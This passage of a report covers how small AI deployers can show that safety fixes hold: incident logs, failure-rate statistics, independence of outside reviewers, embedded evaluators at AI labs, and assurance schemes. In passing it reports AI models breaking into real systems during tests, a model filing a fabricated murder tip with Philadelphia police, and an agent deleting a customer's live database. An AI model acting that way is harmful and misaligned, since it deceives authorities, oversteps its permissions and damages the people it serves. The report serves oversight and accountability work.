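Attackers also gain less from the list of exclusions than buyers do. An attacker can buy Alder's bear and find out in a few minutes whether it behaves worse in Spanish, but a family has no practical way to learn that Alder never checked. The person who triggers a fault in a toy is usually a child who isn't trying to attack anything, and keeping the exclusions secret doesn't protect that child.

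The objection is strongest for a fault that the firm has found but not yet repaired. Alder shouldn't publish the words that produced its two failures while the bear is still in children's bedrooms. It can say that there were two failures, that both came after half an hour, and that the bear will end every conversation after twenty minutes until the firm has repaired them.

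## Incident logs as evidence that a fix holds

Once Alder has repaired its bear and lifted the twenty-minute limit, its customers' children will test the repair far harder than the red team did, just by talking to the toy. Alder will learn from this only if it keeps an incident log, a dated record of what goes wrong in real use.

Here, an *incident* is a failure that reaches someone, whether or not it harms them. A *near miss* is a failure that is stopped before it reaches anyone, as when a filter cuts the bear off before it can explain matches. The OECD defines incidents more narrowly, as events that lead to harm, and calls events that could plausibly do so "hazards". A firm can use either scheme, as long as it does so consistently.

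Near misses are worth logging because they are more common than incidents. If a filter stops 95% of bad replies, there will be about 19 near misses for every incident, so a new fault will usually show up among the near misses first.

Three entries from Alder's log might look like this:

| Happened | Version | Event | Severity | Detected | Action | Seen before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 2.4 | Told a child where to find knives | Serious | 6 May, parent's email | New filter (version 2.5), 7 May | No |
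| 19 May | 2.5 | Began to explain how to light a match | Near miss | At once, by the filter | Added to the test prompts | No |
| 2 June | 2.5 | Told a child where to find scissors | Serious | 30 June, random check | Topic blocked, 1 July | Yes, 4 May |

The log also needs the number of conversations in each month, for reasons given below. The June entry is evidence against Alder's fix, because a very similar fault came back in the version meant to correct it. The fault also took four weeks to surface, which a log with only one date per entry would not show.

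Tests before release can't cover questions nobody thought to ask, or show whether a fix still works after a supplier changes the model. They can also miss rare faults. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 300,000 conversations to be fairly sure of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000, while customers who hold 10,000 conversations a day will run into it about every ten days. But a change in logged incidents may not be due to the fix, because the way people use the product also changes. For example, a toy's users in January are mostly new and curious about what it will say, so a difference between December and March may partly reflect changes in how children use it.

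### Twelve incidents, then three

Suppose Birch, the toymaker that didn't test its fix, logged 12 incidents before the fix and 3 afterwards. It announces that incidents are down 75%. Its customers had 400,000 conversations in the first period and 100,000 in the second, so the rates are

12 / 400,000 = 3 per 100,000

3 / 100,000 = 3 per 100,000

The incident count fell by three-quarters because total use of the bear fell by the same proportion. Parents may have put the bear away after reading the news, or Birch may have compared four months of logs with a single later month.

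This doesn't prove that the fix failed, because 3 is a very small count. If incidents are independent and a period should produce λ of them on average, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k incidents:

e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

Three incidents give a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for the true average. The 12 earlier incidents give an interval of 1.6 to 5.2 per 100,000 for the earlier rate. Comparing the two periods directly puts the new rate between 0.18 and 3.7 times the old one, so the fix may have cut the rate by about four-fifths or nearly quadrupled it.

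Even if Birch had logged no incidents in 100,000 conversations after the fix, that would have been only fairly good evidence that it worked. At the old rate, 100,000 conversations produce three incidents on average, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−3), or about 5%. A fix that only halves the rate is even harder to confirm. If Birch logged 6 incidents in another 400,000 conversations, that would be half the old rate, but a drop at least that large would happen about 12% of the time even if the fix did nothing.

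Incidents also cluster. One child who discovers how to make the bear swear may cause five incidents in an afternoon, so Birch should count affected families as well as conversations.

### Better detection can make a safer product look worse

An incident log records only the failures that someone noticed, so the logged failure rate can rise even when a fix works. Suppose a talking toy bear fails in 30 of every 100,000 conversations, and its maker relies on complaints, which catch a tenth of the failures. The log shows 3 failures per 100,000 conversations. The maker then repairs the bear, cutting the true rate to 10 per 100,000, and starts scanning transcripts with software that catches 60% of failures. The log now shows 6 per 100,000, twice the earlier figure, although the true rate has fallen by two thirds.

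A firm can avoid penalising itself by recording how it found each incident and continuing to count complaints separately. If it has kept old transcripts, it can also run the new software on them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found more incidents in 2026 as it searched harder. After an incident at another AI company, it reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access and found three in which the model had broken into real systems, Fortune (2026) reported. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, staff came across transcripts the search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, which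 turned up the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The count went from none to three to four, although nothing about the models' past behaviour had changed. The wide search is reassuring, partly because it found all four known cases again, but that result is still compatible with a search that catches each incident only 47% of the time. All four came from tests built by the same partner, so the search may be worse at spotting other kinds of incident. A small firm can check its own software in the same way, against failures it already knows about.

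### The false tip to Philadelphia's police

A less severe case shows how long a failure can go unnoticed. Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 the model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved killing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

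The police heard about the incident after 81 days, because it took 72 days to detect and another nine to report. Throughout that time, the website had the tip stored, marked as spam, and Anthropic presumably had a record of what its model did. A failure that is on record still doesn't enter an incident log until someone recognises it.

Anthropic misses things despite having far more staff and better monitoring tools than a toymaker with five employees, which suggests that the toymaker will miss things too. But a small deployer may have only a few thousand conversations a day, and software can check all of them overnight.

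The delay before incidents surface also affects how soon a log can support a claim that a fix worked. If a firm's incidents typically take ten weeks to surface, an empty log four weeks after the repair is to be expected whether or not the repair worked.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this case and others, and judges that they had "minimal real-world impact". The police replied that their own safeguards had limited the impact and that this didn't make a fabricated murder tip less serious. Both positions are reasonable, because the spam filter kept the tip from investigators but might have let it through. A log can avoid this disagreement by recording severity in two fields, one for the harm done and one for the harm that could easily have followed.

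Anthropic left out the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore can't independently check many of the details. The Philadelphia case is better supported because the police found the tip in the website's own records.

### Failures missing from the log

The maker of a talking toy probably never hears about most of its failures. A four-year-old won't report a problem, and the parent may be in another room. A customer who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may believe it or just leave.

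Sometimes the logging itself is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting that stopped the filters from blocking dangerous requests or logging flagged messages on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. The setting went uncorrected from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, the filters would have recorded nothing even if someone had asked about weapons. One precaution is to send the application a known bad request every day and check that it appears in the log.

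A firm can also leave failures out on purpose, or partly on purpose. For example, an employee might exclude a conversation because a child "provoked" the bear. To address this, the firm can write an inclusion rule before release, such as logging every reply the filter blocks and every complaint about a dangerous object, whoever started the conversation. The firm can still note in the log that it considers an entry unfair.

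Random sampling catches failures that nobody reported. Suppose Birch grades 2,600 conversations chosen at random from the 400,000 before its fix and finds 5 failures. That rate implies about 770 failures across the 400,000, of which the log has 12. The estimate is rough (anything from 250 to 1,800 is plausible), but even the low end means the log misses nearly all failures. Sampling is much less useful for very rare faults. If Birch had found no failures in the 2,600 conversations, the upper bound on the failure rate would still be about 1 in 870.

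A founder preparing to show her log to a big customer may also be tempted to edit it, changing "serious" to "minor". Software can reveal this with a *hash*, a short string computed from a text. Changing a single letter of the text produces a completely different hash. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the match with the next one. The founder could hide the change by recomputing every later hash, so she has to send the latest one to an outsider regularly. Honest corrections go in as new entries. A firm that wants a simpler method can email a copy of the log to its accountant on the first of every month.

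Hashes can't reveal an incident that the firm never entered, so someone outside the firm also has to keep a count. If a shop has nine complaints about knives and the maker's log has two, the maker should have to account for the other seven. Parents can't compare the two records, but a reviewer with access to both can.

### Keeping records of children's conversations

Checking that a fix holds is easier if a firm keeps every conversation, but that is a bad idea when the customers are children. Transcripts may contain a child's name, school and worries, and stored transcripts can be stolen. As a compromise, Curio stores transcripts from its talking rocket for 90 days. A firm with that limit couldn't find a January incident in August, as Anthropic did. Anthropic was searching mostly its own tests, so it could keep them longer without reducing any family's privacy.

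A toymaker can get much of the benefit with less intrusion. Software can check each conversation soon after it ends, keep the ones it flags and a random 1% of the rest, and delete everything else. From 100,000 conversations, that leaves about 1,000 unflagged ones for a person to read. The company should tell parents about this before they buy the bear. After a few months, it can delete the remaining transcripts and keep only the log entries and monthly totals.

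Once the conversations are deleted, nobody can check whether the grader was right or search them for a fault that nobody knew to look for. This seems a fair tradeoff for a toy, but less clearly so for an agent with permission to delete a company's customer records, where the log is more about the agent's commands than anyone's private life. Replit's customers would probably want those commands kept for years.

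### What pilots report, and to whom

Aviation has had a confidential channel for near misses since 1976. Under the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who strays off course or misreads an instruction can report it to NASA rather than to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details before sharing the report, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

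This gives people a reason to report mistakes that nobody else noticed. A similar system would suit small AI deployers, who each see too few incidents to learn much alone. One toymaker could learn from another's report that a particular model gets worse after half an hour. But NASA's reports are voluntary, so they don't show how common a problem is. And if AI deployers' reports were anonymous, a parent couldn't use them to check whether Birch's fix worked.

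The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, names the products and companies involved in incidents, so anyone can search it for a fault that came back after a company announced a fix. The database relies heavily on news coverage, so a product's absence from it is weak evidence that a fix held. PIRG's tests of Kumma, a toy bear, made the news, but most such toys will never get that coverage.

The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, addresses differences in how countries and databases describe incidents. It sets out 29 criteria, only some of them mandatory, covering matters such as the system involved and the harm. A small firm could use the same headings in its log, but it would also have to record the number of conversations, because it can't calculate a failure rate from incident descriptions alone.

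### The EU's logging and reporting duties

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, as it defines them, to record events automatically, and firms must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for the gravest disruptions.

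The Act uses "deployer" differently from this report. A start-up that builds a CV-screening tool on a rented model and sells it under its own name is usually a "provider" under the Act, and the employer who uses the tool is the deployer. The Act covers both, according to the law firm Cooley. An employer that discovers a serious incident has to tell the provider first, and then the authorities.

Most of the small products discussed here fall outside these duties. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk. An AI tutor that grades students' exams would probably qualify, but an ordinary note-taker or customer-service chatbot would not. AI in a toy can be high-risk under the separate rules for regulated products, but only if the toy needs assessment by an outside body before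 sale, and many toys don't.

The duties also start later than planned. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, as AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms. The rules for AI built into regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Act should take full effect in 2028.

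The logging duties are among the postponed rules. The duty to report serious incidents is in a different chapter, so its start date is less clear, but it covers only high-risk systems and will probably have little practical effect until the postponed rules apply. Suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* notes that the amendment simplifies obligations for smaller organisations, though a small firm with a high-risk system still has to comply.

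The 15 days start only when a firm becomes aware of an incident. Anthropic told Philadelphia's police about the false tip nine days after finding it, so it would have met such a deadline even though 72 days had passed before it found the tip. A firm that never looks at its transcripts may never become aware of an incident, so its 15 days may never start.

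## Third-party review and the reviewer's independence

In *third-party review*, someone other than the deployer examines the deployer's claims. For example, a reviewer reading Birch's incident log might notice that nobody had read a transcript since May, and could warn parents that the lack of new entries doesn't show that there were no incidents. Whether the warning reaches parents depends on who hired the reviewer, what the contract allowed the reviewer to see, and who decides what to publish.

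### Five kinds of reviewer

A commissioned tester works for the deployer, as did the security firm that tried to break into HubSpot's Breeze agents. An auditor compares a product with criteria that somebody else wrote. An uninvited tester buys the product and publishes what it finds, as PIRG did with Kumma. A regulator investigates under legal powers. Customers can also retest a product. For example, a hospital could regrade a few hundred of Pieces's summaries.

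| Reviewer | Who chooses it? | Who pays? | What can it see? | Who sets the scope? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned tester | Deployer | Deployer | Whatever the deployer allows | Deployer, often with the tester | Usually the deployer |
| Auditor | Usually the deployer | Usually the deployer | What the criteria require | Author of the criteria | Depends on the scheme or law |
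| Uninvited tester | Nobody | Donors, readers or grants | What any buyer can see | Tester | Tester |
| Regulator | The law | Taxpayers | Often internal records | The law and the regulator | Regulator, within confidentiality rules |
| Customer | Nobody | Customer | Its own copy, plus anything in the contract | Customer | Customer, unless the contract forbids it |

A firm can call a review "independent" because the reviewer is independent in one respect, without mentioning the others. Suppose Birch hires a university laboratory that owns no shares in the company and does careful work, but Birch chooses the questions and can withhold the report if it dislikes the findings. The claim "tested by an independent laboratory" would be true, but most parents would assume the laboratory had more independence than it did.

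A firm that chooses its own reviewer can quietly hire several and publish only a favorable report. If each reviewer independently has a 30% chance of missing a fault in an AI system, a firm that hires four has a 76% chance of getting at least one clean report. The firm can prevent the suspicion that it did this by publicly naming its reviewer before testing starts.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on reviewers' independence comes from factories in India. From 1996, the state of Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The system had sensible safeguards on paper. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, had to be recertified every two years, and could lose the certificate for inaccurate reports.

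The audit system still worked badly. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and people in the industry said one could be bought for $200 to $300. For most plants, this was less than the cost of taking and analysing the readings, so some auditors were presumably inventing numbers.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly put half of them under new rules for two years:

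1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Auditors received a flat fee from a central pool instead of from the plant. The fee covered the cost of measuring and left a modest profit.
3. A technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, at the same places and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of such a *back-check* but not when one would happen.
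4. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks.

The other half of the plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end, the researchers ran unannounced back-checks at a random sample of those plants too, which let them measure how often auditors misreported under the ordinary system.

Under that system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings sat just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings are spread), and the dirtiest plants cut the most. This is consistent with the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

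Some auditors worked under both systems in the same season, and they reported more truthfully for clients under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the different arrangement, not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues report some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped separately. They also caution that the results may not carry over to other industries.

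### What a toymaker could copy

The flat fee is the easiest part to copy. Alder can pay its reviewer in full before testing starts, so that the reviewer loses no money by reporting bad results. The fee also has to cover the work. Reading 300 conversations at five minutes each takes 25 hours. If a reviewer claims to have done this and the review cost $200, a buyer who learns the price should suspect that the reviewer skipped most of the conversations or left the grading to software.

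Back-checks are also cheap, since a second person could regrade a random 20% of the conversations here in five hours. If the first reviewer had made up ten grades, the sample would have an 89% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8^10). The second reviewer should grade the same transcripts rather than hold new conversations, because the bear's answers vary. Alder can tie part of the fee to how often the two reviewers agree, as Gujarat did in the second year.

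A single firm can't really assign itself a reviewer at random, since it would be drawing from its own list. Ten toymakers could assign reviewers at random by paying into a common fund and letting a trade association draw the names. Alder could manage a weaker version alone by listing three qualified reviewers and letting its largest customer choose.

The regulator is the hardest part of the Gujarat arrangement to copy. The plants there presumably cleaned up because they expected accurate reports to reach somebody who could close them down. A toymaker's review also needs a reader who can act on it, most likely a large shop that won't stock the toy without seeing the full report.

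### Evolv's weapons scanners

Evolv Technologies sells scanners that use AI to detect weapons as people walk into schools and stadiums. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, at the University of Southern Mississippi, tested one and published a favourable report. In 2022 the BBC reported that a fuller, private version contained worse results, including a 42% miss rate for large knives over 24 walk-throughs. IPVM, a security industry trade publication, reported that Evolv had helped edit the public version.

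Ten misses in 24 is a small sample, consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 22% to 63%. But even a 22% miss rate would have mattered to a head teacher deciding whether to buy the scanner. The centre seems to have done real tests and found a weakness. The arrangement failed on the criterion in the table's last column, because the company under review influenced what the public could read.

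Evolv argued that publishing a scanner's weaknesses would help attackers. That argument is stronger for a weapons scanner than for a toy, and it could justify withholding which knives got through and how someone carried them, but not letting a school believe that the scanner catches knives reliably.

Evolv later said that a British government security agency had tested its technology, but the BBC reported in 2024 that the agency doesn't do that kind of testing. A private laboratory had tested the scanner against the agency's specifications, and the laboratory objected when Evolv then said it had "validated" the system. "Tested" is a much weaker word than "validated", because a product can be tested and fail.

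In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, alleged that Evolv had made false claims about how well its scanners detected weapons and ignored harmless objects. The complaint described a 2022 incident in which a student carried a seven-inch knife past a scanner and stabbed another student with it. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. The order imposed no fine, but it barred the company from misrepresenting its scanners' performance or test results and let some schools cancel their contracts. Evolv said the case was about its past marketing, not whether the technology worked.

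The FTC could demand records that IPVM and the BBC had to obtain by other means, but it acted two years after their reports. A school that bought a scanner during those two years had only the journalists' work to rely on.

### New York City's bias audits

A law can set many of the terms of a review in advance. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor can't have helped build the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, though either may choose the auditor and pay for the audit.

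The main measurement is an *impact ratio*, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can post a low one and keep using the tool. The lack of a minimum isn't necessarily a defect, since applicants and lawyers can act on the ratio, but only if the employer posts it.

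For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking New York City's Local Law 144, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement and lets employers decide whether theirs does. An applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or has ignored the law.

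The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller (a different official from the city comptroller, who audited the business chatbot) reported that the responsible department had received two complaints in two years. When the state comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

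Few complaints were to be expected, since applicants rejected by software usually don't know that software was involved. Rules about an auditor's independence do little when nobody checks whether the audit took place. A toymaker that promises an annual review should give a publication date, so that a missed review is easy to notice.

### What testing through the interface can miss

PIRG tested Kumma the way a family would use it, by talking to it. Buying the bear in a shop has a large advantage, because the tester gets the same bear as everyone else. A firm that knows it is under review can supply a special version, or its product may behave differently under test. In 2015, US regulators found that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests.

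Someone talking to a bear hears only its final answers. Suppose Alder's and Birch's bears each get through 50 conversations without a failure, but the firms' records show that the filter intervened once for Alder's bear and 30 times for Birch's. Birch's bear would fail often if the filter stopped working, and only a reviewer with the records could know that. Talking to the bear also doesn't show which model produced an answer, whether the firm recently changed its instructions, how often it fails with real children, or whether anyone reads the alerts.

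Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case about the largest AI developers. Outside evaluators have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo objects that some serious risks arise earlier, while the developer is using the model internally, and that many depend on the procedures and controls around the model. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from deeper access, but its point about procedures and controls also applies to small deployers, since a reviewer can't learn how a toy's maker would respond to a complaint about knives by talking to the toy.

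A five-person firm can fix most of this in an afternoon by giving the reviewer the model's instructions, the filter settings, the version history, the incident log, and flagged transcripts with children's names removed. The reviewer should still buy a second bear from a shop and check that it behaves like the first. Neither the firm nor the reviewer can look inside the supplier's model, and the review should say so.

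### Two sets of terms from late 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. A small firm such as a toymaker is in a very different position, but the agreements are still useful to it because the evaluators have published many of the terms.

In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from the nonprofit METR had begun work with "employee-like access". Six METR staff moved into the company's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require some redactions. Anthropic also wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

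OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, named four assessors, each with its own task: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), so its role is closer to that of a commissioned tester.

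Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions a reviewer works under. Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests, which Transluce says isn't comparable to employee-like access. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Transluce keeps editorial control, takes no payment, and will publish which requests OpenAI granted or refused. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

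Critics told NPR that this fell well short of the September promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. It also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

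Giving a reviewer generous access to evidence doesn't guarantee that readers will see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had much worse terms for their earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They explain that Anthropic could have vetoed the review altogether, yet the company redacted nothing. They had worked only from Anthropic's own internal report, so they probably had less confidential information to reveal.

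Readers of a heavily redacted report have to trust the reviewer's judgement instead of checking the evidence. That is better than trusting the company if the reviewer is free to disagree with the company. A toymaker has far fewer secrets than Anthropic and can offer a reviewer better terms in a one-page letter. The letter can let the reviewer publish without the toymaker's approval, limit redactions to children's details and wording that would help someone reproduce an unrepaired fault, and let the reviewer tell readers if a redaction affected the conclusions.

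The letter also needs to limit how long the firm can delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish. This is reasonable for a fault that others could exploit, but without a deadline a firm could keep promising a fix for a year. Thirty days would be plenty to fix a filter, and the toymaker should suspend sales in the meantime if the fault is dangerous.

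### Quoting the convenient half

Even when a reviewer does everything right, the firm may quote only the flattering part of the review. FoloToy's use of PIRG's phrase "better behaved" was a mild case, since FoloToy linked to the whole report.

In its other November report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models in use in July were low. In the same sentence, METR adds that it was plausible the models "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". A company could accurately quote only the first half of that sentence and leave readers unaware that its reviewer thought the models may have crossed the threshold.

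A link to the full report helps, but few parents will open it. A better precaution is for the reviewer to write a two-sentence summary with the main good result and the main bad one, and for the contract to forbid the firm from quoting only part of it. Alder's might read: "We found no failures in 300 twenty-minute conversations in English. In longer conversations, the bear twice told us where to find knives." Alder's marketing staff would rather print only the first sentence, so the contract has to set this rule before anyone knows the results.

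### Is a paid review worth anything?

Many people will dismiss any review that the firm paid for, because a reviewer who wants to be hired again has a reason to please the client, and Gujarat's ordinary auditors did favor their clients.

Payment alone doesn't make a review unreliable. The auditors in Gujarat's new system were also paid, at above-market rates, but they reported more honestly when the plant no longer chose them or controlled their fee and someone checked their work. How far a buyer should discount a paid review depends on those arrangements. Suppose half of all toy bears are faulty, and every reviewer passes all the good ones. If a reviewer who wants repeat business also passes 80% of the faulty bears, a pass raises the chance that a bear is good from 50% to only 56%. If a reviewer with a fixed fee and back-checks passes 10% of the faulty ones, a pass raises it to 91%. Bad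 news from a paid reviewer is credible under either arrangement, because the reviewer had reason to leave it out.

Unpaid reviewers have interests too. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it hopes OpenAI will give it broader access in 2027. A campaign group gets more attention for an alarming result than for a dull one. These pressures are weaker than a client's threat to withhold a fee, but they influence the reviewer in much the same way.

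Large companies haven't solved the problem of reviewers being paid by the companies they review either. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has reasons beyond the fee to stay on good terms with a leading developer.

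A toymaker with five employees can't count on a nonprofit to test its bear for free, so refusing to credit any paid review would leave parents with only the founder's word. Alder can pay its reviewer in advance and publish the fee, but the reviewer may still hope for next year's contract. Alder could promise to use a different reviewer next year, but Gujarat's old rules forced plants to change auditors every three years and the false reports continued. Alder should therefore pay for the back-checks as well.

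## Voluntary assurance schemes

Alder had to negotiate its reviewer's fee, access and right to publish from scratch. An *assurance scheme*, a standing programme that tests, audits or certifies against published criteria, settles many of these terms in advance. It also gives the firm a badge to print on the box. The badge may cover how the firm is managed, whether the firm followed its own procedures for some months, or how the product behaved in a test. Good management does not guarantee a safe product, so a well-managed firm can still sell a bear that tells children where to find knives.

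### What the badges cover

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which a firm governs its use of AI. An auditor reads documents, interviews staff and samples records. At Alder, the auditor might follow the knife complaint from the parent's email to the new filter to check that Alder followed its own rules, but wouldn't have to test the bear by talking to it.

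Firms can easily overstate what such a certificate shows. When Cedars Digital (2026), which sells carbon-accounting software, announced that it had met the standard, its chief operating officer called the certificate a promise that the company's AI "is governed properly, without compromise". In the same announcement, a representative of the certifier, SGS, said only that the company had set up a governance framework aligned with international standards. An audit can support this narrower claim, but not the chief operating officer's.

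Anyone can issue a certificate, so national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. In November 2025, BSI (2025) announced that it was the first certifier accredited by the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) for this standard, and warned of a possible "wild west" of unaccredited AI auditors. BSI gains business from that warning, but buyers can act on it by checking whether a certifier is accredited.

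SOC 2 comes from the American accountancy profession. An accountant reports on a service company's controls over security and, if the company wishes, over availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the accountant's tests and any exceptions. SOC 2 produces an opinion, not a certificate. Companies mostly show the report to business customers under a confidentiality agreement, so consumers such as parents are unlikely to see it.

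The company writes its own SOC 2 controls, so the report's value as evidence for a fix depends heavily on what those controls require. If Alder's control is "we review safety before each release", a clean Type 2 report gives a buyer almost no evidence about how the bear talks about knives. If the control is "we release nothing until it has passed 300 held-out conversations about dangerous objects", a clean report is good evidence that the fix survived the updates in that period. However, SOC 2 wasn't designed to assess what a toy bear says to children, and few toymakers would think of using it this way.

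AIUC-1 combines an audit with product tests. AIUC, the start-up behind it, also arranges insurance for AI agents. According to the audit firm Schellman, AIUC helps the company close gaps and tests the system in production for problems such as data leaks, harmful outputs and unsafe use of tools, then an outside auditor decides whether the company conforms. The newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to the scheme's consortium, reports that tests take place every quarter and certification every year. Tests of unsafe tool use could have been relevant to Replit, whose agent deleted a customer's live database.

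The scheme has weaknesses. AIUC tests systems that it has helped to improve, accredits its own auditors, and lets companies choose which of their agents to submit. But if its tests miss dangerous agents, insurance claims should eventually reveal it, so AIUC is under more pressure than most certifiers to test well.

Here is roughly the most that Alder could honestly say about its knife fix under each arrangement. (AIUC-1 is aimed at business agents, so a toymaker would be an unusual applicant.)

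| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What Alder could say |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the firm manages AI | "We handled the complaint under a certified management system" |
| SOC 2 Type 1 | The design of controls on one date | "On 1 June we had a suitable rule for retesting before each release" |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether the controls operated | "We followed that rule from June to November" |
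| AIUC-1 | Controls, plus tests of the product | "Version 2.5 passed the scheme's tests in June", adding "including on knives" only if that is true |
| Outside product test | The product's behaviour | "A tester found no failures in 300 conversations about dangerous objects with version 2.5" |

Only the last two rows contain evidence about what the bear does. The Type 2 report is a useful supplement because a product test goes out of date, and the report can show that Alder kept repeating the test.

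### Singapore's pilot

Singapore has gone further than most countries in organising product tests. In February 2025 IMDA, the agency behind the Starter Kit, and its nonprofit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. By May they had matched 17 companies that had built or deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. Each test had to cover the whole application, not just the model, and the tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed it. Sixteen of the 17 applications were in use, seven of them only in beta or with a limited group of users. Twelve served employees, and five, including Changi Airport's virtual concierge, served the public.

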